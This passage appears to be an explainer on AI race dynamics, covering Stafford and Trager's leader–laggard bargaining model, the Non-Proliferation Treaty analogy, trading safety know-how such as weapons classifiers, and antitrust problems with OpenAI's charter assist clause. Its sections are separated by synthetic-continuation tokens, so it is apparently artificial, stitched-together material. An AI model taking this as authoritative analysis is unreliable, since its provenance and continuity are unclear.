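Payments stop working in the second year, but full sharing works indefinitely. The last column adds stickiness, which is not part of Stafford and Trager's argument. If the laggard can use only half of what it receives, its threat stops being credible in the fourth year, and it may again refuse the deal at the start. To make the bargain last, a leader would have to send people and data along with its papers.

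Stafford and Trager find that when winning is very valuable, a leader and a laggard can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and one far behind can't put enough pressure on the leader to get a deal. The deal can work even if neither side can fully check that the other is complying.

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. They accept that military alliances also help explain the gap.

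The laggard has to want what the leader offers, and it may not if the leader offers only safety know-how. A developer whose executives see no need for a weapons classifier would give up nothing to get one, but it might trade for one that was also cheaper to run and refused fewer customers. Sharing safety know-how is legally awkward when it also has commercial value, though that value could make the know-how worth trading for.

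States can make this bargain without worrying about antitrust law, but two American companies could not. OpenAI's charter contains a related promise, in which the company that is behind does the helping. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AI with general human-level abilities before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead thinks keeping this promise might count as an illegal agreement to restrict output.
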